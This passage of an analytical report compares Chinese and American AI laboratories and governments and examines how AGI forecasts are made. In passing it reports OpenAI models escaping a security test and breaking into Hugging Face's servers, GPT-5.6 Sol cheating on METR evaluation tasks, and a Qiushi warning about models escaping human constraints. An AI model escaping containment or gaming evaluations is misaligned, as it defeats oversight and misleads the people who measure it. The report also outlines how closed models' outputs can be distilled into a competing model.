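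Followers can learn from published research what other laboratories achieved and how they did it. Chinese laboratories publish so much that they can build on each other's work, as Zhipu did with DeepSeek's attention method. Researchers who change employers can also bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which promising experiments failed. Yao Shunyu could bring such knowledge from OpenAI to Tencent without taking any code.

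None of this gives a follower the leader's data on how people use its products. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed laboratories will pull ahead by training directly on user feedback. Developers of open models get less of this feedback because many customers run the models on their own computers or through another company.

### Distillation

A follower can copy a stronger model more directly through distillation, which means training on its outputs. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a stronger model gives three candidates 70%, 20% and 10%, a developer with access to those probabilities can train a weaker model to reproduce them. Training minimizes the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all possible next tokens, which is zero only when the weaker model's probabilities, *q*, match the stronger model's, *p*.

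A customer who buys access to a closed model usually gets only its text output, which is still valuable for training agents. The customer can give the model thousands of programming tasks, keep the runs that pass the tests, and fine-tune another model on those runs. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, the output from 200,000 runs of 50,000 tokens each would cost about $500,000. That would be cheap for a company like DeepSeek, where half the core researchers were reportedly labeling data.

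Distillation itself is common and legal, and Moonshot used it to merge nine versions of K3 into one. The dispute is about distilling American models without their developers' permission, since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

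Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States that July. It quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several.

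Moonshot has denied that distillation explains K3. 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that the company attributed K3's improvement to original work on its architecture. 佘 adds that Moonshot still released K3.1 Pro after American laboratories had strengthened their defenses against distillation. Both points are reasonable, but neither rules out distillation. A company can design its own architecture and still fine-tune the model on another model's outputs, and Moonshot could have collected outputs before the defenses improved.

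K3's uneven results are weak evidence on the other side. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so much weaker at exploiting software flaws than at other tasks. American models often refuse such requests, so a company copying their outputs would collect few good examples. But Moonshot might have trained K3 less on this skill, and K3.1 Pro no longer had the weakness when AISI tested it.

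Distillation has a built-in delay because nobody can copy a model's outputs before getting access to the model. If it takes three months to collect the data, train on it and release the result, distillation alone can't bring the gap below three months. The delay gets longer when a laboratory keeps a model to itself or limits it to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

### Why Chinese laboratories release their weights

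Most leading Chinese laboratories publish the weights of at least some of their best models, even though anyone can use them without paying the developer. Foreign businesses may not want to send private data to a Chinese company, but they can run an open-weight model on their own servers. Publishing weights also helps a developer with few chips, because its customers or other cloud companies supply the computing power. A free model is also effective advertising for a company that isn't yet well known. CAISI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's products were contributing to a rapid rise in the global use of Chinese models. Liang's reported reasons for publishing weights, employee pride and a stable team, are more specific to DeepSeek.

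Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the price was half that of Opus 5.5. Alibaba has gone further and kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private, which suggests that openness is a strategy for winning customers that a company may drop once it has them.

Open weights reduce the value of an American lead without removing it. Once K3.1 Pro is free to download, Anthropic can charge a premium only for what Fable 5.2 does better, so it has to keep improving its models to keep its margins. Interconnects calls the result perpetual catch-up, in which open models make existing tasks much cheaper while the best closed models make new ones possible.

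Open weights would be a much bigger problem for a Chinese laboratory if it took the lead. If Moonshot published the weights of the world's best model, American companies could download them the same day, study them and run the model on far more chips. To keep a lead, a Chinese laboratory would probably have to stop publishing the weights of its best models.

The lag also determines how long defenders have to prepare. Epoch gave Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 the published fixes for flaws in the Firefox browser before those fixes had reached users. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. A laboratory with a closed model can block an attacker's account, but Zhipu can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. If open models are four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, software companies have about that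 long to fix the flaws that the best closed models can find.

### What Chinese leaders expected

At the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap with the United States might be widening. Between DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025 and Qwen3.7-Max in May 2026, the gap on Epoch's index did widen, from 6.6 to 8.2 points, but the Chinese lag in time fell from 229 days to 159. Both countries' models were improving faster than before.

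K3 then reduced the gap by both measures. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought the gap could shrink to "weeks". That was too optimistic, as K3 was 133 days behind on Epoch's index and 95 on Raschka's, and by September 1 no other Chinese model had beaten it on Epoch's. Meanwhile OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, and Chinese commentators began to ask whether their country's models were finished.

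K3.1 Pro narrowed the gap again in October, scoring 55 on the Intelligence Index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 and behind only Opus 5.5 at 58. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis changes the index's tests from time to time, which may account for part of the wider gap, but Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had also come out in the meantime.

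In the leaked remarks from May 2026, Liang hoped to cut the gap to six months or even three. DeepSeek's progress is hard to judge. Its updated V4 Pro scored 155.18 on Epoch's index on August 13, which puts it 189 days, or just over six months, behind GPT-5.3 Codex. But a score 0.11 points lower would only have matched GPT-5.2 Pro's 155.07 from December 2025, putting DeepSeek eight months behind. There is a stronger case that Moonshot has reached three months, at least on general benchmarks.

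Lin Junyang gave a Chinese company a 20% chance of leading the world by some point between 2029 and 2031, so nothing in 2026 could prove the estimate wrong. Lin called that figure "very optimistic", but it looks less so now that K3.1 Pro has briefly held second place. Still, a laboratory can stay three months behind for years without getting ahead, because copying proven methods and distilling stronger models both require someone else to go first. To lead, a Chinese laboratory would have to find something that American laboratories haven't, such as a working method for continual learning, and keep it to itself long enough to use it.

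## Whether the two governments share the laboratories' goal

Neither government has publicly committed itself to building AGI. China's government supports AGI research, but its firm targets are for how widely people use AI. American officials constantly talk about winning an AI race but disagree about whether it is a race to AGI. Analysts also disagree about whether China is racing to build AGI, partly because they mean different things by a race.

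### The case that China wants something else

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and physical integration, and that with a few exceptions they talk less about AGI than Americans do. One of its examples of efficiency is quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory they need, so the model can run on fewer chips. On adoption, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, and Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. On physical integration, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have launched a phone whose assistant operates apps for its owner, and several Chinese companies are racing to mass-produce humanoid robots.

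Brookings gives two main reasons for this. Chinese companies can't buy enough chips to compete on compute, and the state steers them toward adoption and robots.

This is good evidence of what Chinese companies do now, but weaker evidence of what they ultimately want. A laboratory that wanted AGI but had few chips would also work on efficiency. Work on robots is also consistent with pursuing AGI, because some prominent Chinese scientists think AGI needs a body. The exceptions that Brookings names, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba, run two of the country's most important AI developers.

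Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). His claim is about a race for dominance, so it would still hold if China funded AGI research for economic growth.

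### How the race story took hold in Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the story to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The same year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman asked American intelligence officials for billions of dollars in public funding, saying that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

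Other companies soon used the argument too. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, cited China when they pushed for a bigger Pentagon AI budget. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

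AGI became the goal later. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for more AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Some of its staff and their associates went on to work on technology policy in the Biden White House, which restricted chip exports to China in October 2022. After ChatGPT came out the next month, several officials came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. If they are right, a lead of a few months matters enormously. If AGI arrives gradually, the country behind has time to catch up, and delaying that country by a few months achieves much less.

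Companies have used the race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China doesn't build powerful AI first, while Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign against a California bill on safety testing, warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan and tied each of its proposals to the rivalry.

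This history is good evidence that companies exaggerated the race when it suited them, but it doesn't show that the race is imaginary. Even if Altman's story was baseless in 2017, a race could have started since, and Moonshot is now about three months behind the best American models on sale. The critics are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. Transformer's article draws heavily on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, and its account of Chinese priorities quotes the argument that Brookings published. But Transformer discloses that its main funder also financed some of the groups that shaped Biden's chip policy, so the article was not simply written to please its backers.

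### The case that AGI is central to Beijing's strategy

The Jamestown Foundation argues that the Chinese Communist Party wants both AGI and applications. It wants breakthroughs so that China controls its own general-purpose AI, and adoption because it brings growth and political legitimacy. Each is supposed to help the other. For example, factories that use agents help pay for the next model, and a better model then makes the factories more productive. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, has also said it is wrong to claim that China pursues only applications.

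The best evidence for this view comes from local governments and state research bodies, which have named AGI as a goal:

- **Beijing.** In 2020 the city and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), whose task is to build general agents with the core cognitive abilities of people. In 2023 the city published measures for pooling compute from several clouds, opening up training data and "exploring new paths toward AGI".
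- **Anhui.** The province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and co-hosted a national competition with more than 300 project teams. Some winners could get large subsidies if they set up there.
- **Chinese Academy of Sciences.** In 2024 its software institute opened a center for AGI software, which studies how large models work.
- **Shanghai.** In April 2025 the city started an AGI program covering robots, scientific AI and brain-inspired systems, among other fields.

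BIGAI is an AGI project with state funding, but its director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that scaling up language models will lead to AGI, so the institute isn't following OpenAI's approach. Anhui's competition was for applications of general AI, but paying winners to move to the province looks like ordinary industrial policy described with a fashionable term.

Translation adds to the confusion because the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", as Transformer points out. A provincial official who uses it may mean a model that can serve both a bank and a hospital, rather than one that matches the whole range of human mental work.

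### What the national plans promise

Jamestown argues that AGI has been on the national agenda since the State Council's 2017 plan, which lists "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" among its research topics. It also says that national policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the Chinese term for AGI, although the term appears in the original Chinese of that phrase. The phrase shows an early interest in generality, but one research topic is too little to establish the purpose of the whole plan.

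Jamestown also relies on speeches by Xi Jinping. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI, and in April 2025 he told the Politburo to seize the initiative and win the advantage. Jamestown concedes that Xi didn't mention AGI in 2018 but says the speech presupposed it. Governments speak this way about many technologies, so the speeches are weak evidence that the Chinese government shares the laboratories' goal unless spending or orders followed.

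The State Council's AI Plus initiative, announced in August 2025, has much firmer goals. It calls for AI throughout science, industry, consumption, public administration and other fields. The State Council wants adoption of smart devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035, China is supposed to have entered a new stage as an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society".

According to Transformer, the initiative doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Jamestown doesn't quote any mention either, but argues that by making agents and large models the foundation of the economy, the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI" as a national goal. Jamestown reads too much into an adoption target. A company that uses an agent just to book meeting rooms can count toward the 90%, and an AGI used only inside one laboratory would add almost nothing to it.

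China's current five-year plan, released in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer considers this wording cautious and noncommittal. The Party's Central Committee has been more forceful about applications. Yu Xiaohui (2026), who heads a state research institute for information technology, writes in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, an article in the Party journal Qiushi, that the Committee called for AI Plus to go ahead across the board and for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. By contrast, "explore" suggests that the government wants to keep AGI open as a field of research. The clause still shows that Beijing has some interest in AGI.

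State theorists tend to agree. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, Yang Jianlei (2026) calls AI a "production tool" and says people don't really want to develop another mind independent of humanity. Yang also wants China to stop depending on the Western method of piling up computing power and electricity. But Yang regrets that China tends to follow other countries' discoveries, and wants the state to back long, risky basic research. Yu, too, describes AI as moving from "passive training" to "self-evolution". Neither writer thinks China can succeed by adopting what others invent.

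State investment in DeepSeek would be stronger evidence than essays that the Chinese government shares the company's goal, but reports of a state stake conflict with Liang's leaked denial. Even a large stake would not prove a shared goal, because a state chip fund, for example, might invest to secure DeepSeek as a customer for Chinese chips.

### Qiushi's warning about an intelligence explosion

On November 16, 2026, Qiushi published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an article on global AI governance signed Qing Yuan. Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that people didn't intend and might even threaten human survival.

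jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. Some Chinese readers take the key term, 智能爆发, in the looser sense of an "intelligence burst", which could just mean rapid progress. The stronger reading fits the article better, because Qing also writes that advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution.

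The warning is only one sentence in a long article. Qing also discusses faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and the gap between rich and poor countries, and criticizes unnamed countries for export controls. Qing's proposals include red lines, early-warning systems and a larger role for the United Nations. Qing asks governments to leave industry room to experiment and doesn't call for a slowdown. A frightening risk helps the case for the international bodies China favors, but faked recordings and cyberattacks would have supported it without any mention of human survival.

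Qiushi's website had published a similar position in July, after OpenAI models escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026) used the incident to argue that loss of control is a real risk and that American policy pays too little attention to safety, but insisted that refusing to develop AI was never the answer.

A belief in an intelligence explosion could lead Beijing either to try to get there first or to try to prevent it. The article is therefore good evidence that people close to the leadership take the idea seriously, though it is weak evidence of whether China has joined or rejected a race. jacquesthibs cautions that it might also reflect the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

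Other Chinese writers separate AGI from superintelligence, which would let Beijing welcome AGI while fearing superintelligence. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, interviewed in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), describes AGI as an information-processing tool with broad uses. He thinks superintelligence would be more like a living being, with thoughts people might not understand, and says it is better to slow down a bit than to rush into danger. Zeng is giving a personal opinion, but Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), a commentary on a speech Xi gave in July, says AI should be humanity's "trusted tool", which hardly describes a machine with authority over its users.

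### What Washington has asked for and done

The clearest official call for a state AGI program came from the United States. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission can't spend money or give orders to laboratories, so its recommendation shows only what some advisers in Washington wanted.

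Even some people who talk about a race opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Less than two months later, Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* reported on a paper in which Wang, Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks warned that an American attempt to monopolize superintelligence could provoke Chinese cyberattacks.

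The Trump administration began its 2025 AI Action Plan by stating that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan mostly calls for measures that would make things easier for companies, including fewer regulations, faster construction of data centers and more government purchases of AI, especially by the military. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Sriram Krishnan, another adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

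Washington has at least two definitions of winning the AI race, and they imply opposite chip policies. Selling Nvidia chips to China helps a rival win if AGI is close and decisive, but it serves the American goal if that goal is market share. When Trump approved sales of the H200 in December 2025, Biden's former national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended looser controls on the grounds that AI progress had plateaued. The mathematical and research results of 2026 have undermined that premise, but the American companies' need for customers could still be an argument for selling chips.

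American policy in 2026 was inconsistent. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that on September 26 Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and claimed a large lead over China. Three days later he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that regulators had 60 days to define the term and that the order was meant to bring scattered state rules under federal oversight. The same day, leading companies signed a voluntary safety agreement with the White House. In November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad, which fits a race to AGI much better than the H200 decision did.

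The order changes the name in all official references to AI, so the new term would apply even to a government chatbot for tax questions. Changing the name doesn't commit anyone to building superintelligence, but some Chinese observers took the change as a sign of a larger plan. Mei Yang (2026), in *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”*, described the United States as turning AI into a project of national strategic competition. Mei drew a large conclusion from a change of terms, much as Jamestown did from the State Council's words about agents. If officials read each other's documents this way, each government could come to believe that the other has ordered a race when it hasn't.

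### Why laboratories and ministries can want different things

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) distinguishes beliefs that lead to different policies. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" expect the first superintelligence to give its owner overwhelming power, so they care most about building it first. Believers in the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the economic or military order, so they care about who uses it and who benefits.

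Much of China's economic policy fits the replacement doctrine. The country's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Sheehan told Transformer that the Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. A planning official with a 2030 adoption target has little to gain from a breakthrough that might come in 2035. Liang, by contrast, reportedly puts AGI first.

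Governments, companies and laboratories can still do business without agreeing about AGI. Suppose a city pays half the cost when a steelworks installs a laboratory's maintenance agents. The city can report that another company is using AI, the steelworks has fewer breakdowns, and the laboratory spends its fee on continual learning research.

When chips are scarce, adoption and frontier research compete for them, although Jamestown expects the two to reinforce each other. A chip running a model for a steelworks can't train a new one at the same time, a problem Lin Junyang complained about at Alibaba. AI Plus could therefore slow AGI research for a few years, even if the revenue speeds it up later.

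China's government doesn't have a single attitude to AI, either. Chen Yixin, who heads the country's top intelligence agency, warned that AI could be an immediate danger to the Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026). Fan Yaolin (2026), in *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能*, argues that AGI is worth having only if people can trace and restrain what it does. Fan's research center belongs to the industry ministry, which is also responsible for getting large models into factories. The intelligence agency fears losing control of information, while the ministry wants every manufacturer to use agents, so they will probably disagree about which models to allow.

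American officials have similar conflicts. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed leading AI companies to discuss putting about 5% of their shares into a vehicle chosen by the government, and that the Pentagon listed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Zhou is a Chinese essayist relying on other accounts, so the details are uncertain. If they are right, the Treasury wanted the government to own part of the leading laboratories while the Pentagon treated one of them as a danger.

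### What a state-led AGI program would look like

A government can easily publish plans and make speeches, so actions that require it to give something up are better evidence of its goals. A government that was serious about building AGI itself would probably take several of the steps in this table.

| Step | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Set a deadline and budget for AGI | The five-year plan calls only for exploring paths to it | An advisory commission proposed a program |
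| Concentrate chips in one project | No concerted national effort; Beijing city has pooled some compute | Private companies hold most of the chips |
| Impose secrecy on research | Leading laboratories publish methods and many weights | Companies guard their own secrets |
| Put AGI ahead of other goals in chip policy | Held up imports of Nvidia's H200 | Approved H200 exports, then restricted rentals abroad |
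| Take control of a laboratory | Reports conflict about a stake in DeepSeek | Reported talks about minority stakes |

Concentrating chips would be the most important step for China. The Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, the cluster that runs Zhipu's model and the chips DeepSeek reportedly plans to install would together equal about 240,000 H100s, if the three don't overlap and the estimates are right. That is about a fifth of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Beijing couldn't match the largest American sites without taking chips from companies that need them to serve customers, and both the companies and their customers would notice.

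China's treatment of the H200 chip is the strongest evidence that Beijing is not putting a race to AGI ahead of everything else. A government that expected AGI to determine the balance of power within two years would have wanted as many of the chips as possible immediately. Beijing held them up to protect its own chip industry. It might have been preparing for a longer race, in which making its own chips matters more than one good year of training. Even that would be a very different policy from the emergency program Altman described in 2017.

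Rendall and colleagues likewise see too little secrecy and technology control for the competition to resemble the nuclear arms race. A secret program would leave few public documents, so their argument doesn't rule one out. Large data centers are harder to hide because analysts can count cooling units in satellite images, but the images don't show whose model is training inside. If DeepSeek or Moonshot suddenly stopped publishing, that would be worth investigating, but the reason might be commercial, as it appears to have been when Alibaba kept the weights of one flagship model private. A commercial explanation would be much harder to believe if several laboratories stopped publishing in the same month and their chips moved to a single operator.

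## How forecasts of AGI are made and what they say

In 2026, most forecasters who gave a date for AGI chose one between 2027 and 2050. They based their dates on extending a trend, modeling how quickly AI will automate AI research, or asking people. Different definitions of AGI explain part of the spread, but forecasts can differ by 20 years even when forecasters use nearly the same definition.

### Extending a trend

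The trend that forecasters use most is METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2, a model from 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the time it takes to grow from *H*<sub>0</sub> to *H* is:

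*t* = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*H*/*H*<sub>0</sub>)

Suppose the best model can handle 16-hour tasks, and a forecaster wants to know when one will handle 160-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, which would take about 13 months if the task length doubles every four months and about 23 months if it doubles every seven.

The latest measurements give similar results. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that time horizons have doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, but every 130.8 days since 2023. In May 2026 METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, at around 16 hours, the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Counting from April, a model would reach 160 hours in June 2027 on the faster trend and in January 2028 on the slower one.

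The starting point has become unreliable, though. In June METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. On the faster trend, the horizon would reach 160 hours in 16 months if it starts at 11.3 hours, or in five months if it starts at 71 hours. A model at 270 hours has already passed that level.

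METR can measure the 80% time horizon better because it is shorter. Mythos Preview's was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching 160 hours would take 5.7 doublings, which would happen by spring 2028 on the faster trend and spring 2029 on the slower one. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% therefore adds about a year.

Smaller errors have little effect on the forecasts. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for noise in the human completion times might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. A 30% cut equals about half a doubling, or about two months of progress.

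The shape of the curve matters much more. METR found that a steady exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. But if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. Two forecasters using the same few years of data could disagree slightly about whether the doublings are getting faster and forecast dates many years apart.

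The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* said the recent pace suggested a median of three years to AGI, but predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable fraction of compute spending.

Even a perfect extrapolation would predict only a test score. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but at different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If a model can do 160-hour programming tasks but its horizon in some other job is a hundred times shorter, that horizon is about an hour and a half. On the faster trend, models would take another two years and five months to reach 160 hours in that job.

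A long horizon is also weak evidence of reliability. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, models would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of hours or days. An employer with a good test suite might get a decade's worth of programming from such a model, but an employer without one would have to check everything after a few hours' worth of work.

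### Modeling automated research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to directly model the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI agents automate AI research and soon produce superintelligence. The group's current model predicts three milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is AGI, which the group defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The third is superintelligence.

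In its summer 2026 update, the AI Futures Project gave a simple version of the model that anyone can work through. Let *u* be how many times faster AI makes programmers today, and *U* how many times faster it would make them once the Automated Coder exists. A speed-up of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity that grows is the speed-up minus 1:

*t* = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speed-up of 2 today, a speed-up of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. That makes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. In the table, the target stays at 20 and the other two numbers vary.

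| Present speed-up | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 23 months | 33 months |
| 2 times | 15 months | 21 months |
| 4 times | 9 months | 13 months |

All of these inputs have some support. A METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. The figure of 4 is the geometric mean from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. The 3.5-month doubling time comes from comparing that survey with an earlier one, then correcting for Mythos Preview being unusually strong. The comparison is shaky because the earlier figure was a median and came from a group chosen for heavy use of Claude Code. Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to other researchers who thought progress was slower.

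The full model adds the growth of compute and AI's help with research before AI can fully automate coding. It also estimates the Automated Coder's arrival in two other ways, from time horizons and revenue. For revenue, the group found that the leading AI company's annualized sales had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group guesses how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn, then estimates when models will reach the corresponding score.

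All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is weak evidence because the same people chose the inputs for every method, and they acknowledge that they may have favored numbers that confirmed their existing views. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had looked at the simple model's results before choosing inputs for the speed-up method.

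Estimates of the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence depend even more on judgment. The most important input is how quickly AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments. Lifland calculated that replacing Kokotajlo's value for this input with his own lengthened the estimate from 1 year to 1.75 years.

The group has revised its dates in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI along the way. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New measurements had persuaded them that time horizons were doubling about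 every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier.

The summer update changed the forecast dates only slightly. It also clarified that the forecasts assume AI companies advance as fast as is technically feasible. A law, a war or a voluntary pause could delay the Automated Coder by years without proving the model wrong.

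### Asking people

The most carefully worded survey of 2026 comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April 20 to May 11. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

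- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much as human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

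News reports tend to omit the condition. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2039. The question also asked panelists to predict one another's opinions, which could lag behind the technology if some of them apply a strict standard. According to comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its account of an earlier question of this kind after critics objected to how it had reported the answers.

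The same panel expected much faster progress on tests. The median superforecaster thought a model would succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, and the median expert said 2030. If METR's recent trend continues, a model will reach that level in late 2026. Superforecasters thus expected a gap of 19 years between an agent that can reliably do a day's programming and one that outperforms good professionals in every office job. Kokotajlo, by contrast, expects automated coding to speed up all later progress.

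Several prominent people gave earlier dates in late 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), down from the five to ten years he gave in March 2025. In November, Digg reported that his colleague Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, changed his forecast more. The Limitless Podcast had earlier summarized his view as a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, argued in a 2025 interview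 with Patel that AGI would take another three decades. In a debate that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation and put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%.

Chinese laboratory leaders rarely give a date for AGI. In ChinaTalk's translation of the AGI-Next summit, four of them discuss AGI at length without saying when they expect it. Tang Jie of Zhipu came closest, but he predicted only that a new paradigm would "definitely emerge" in 2026, which is not the same as AGI. Lin Junyang's 20% estimate concerned which country would lead. Liang Wenfeng's leaked roadmap dates only chain of thought and agents, both of which had already arrived.

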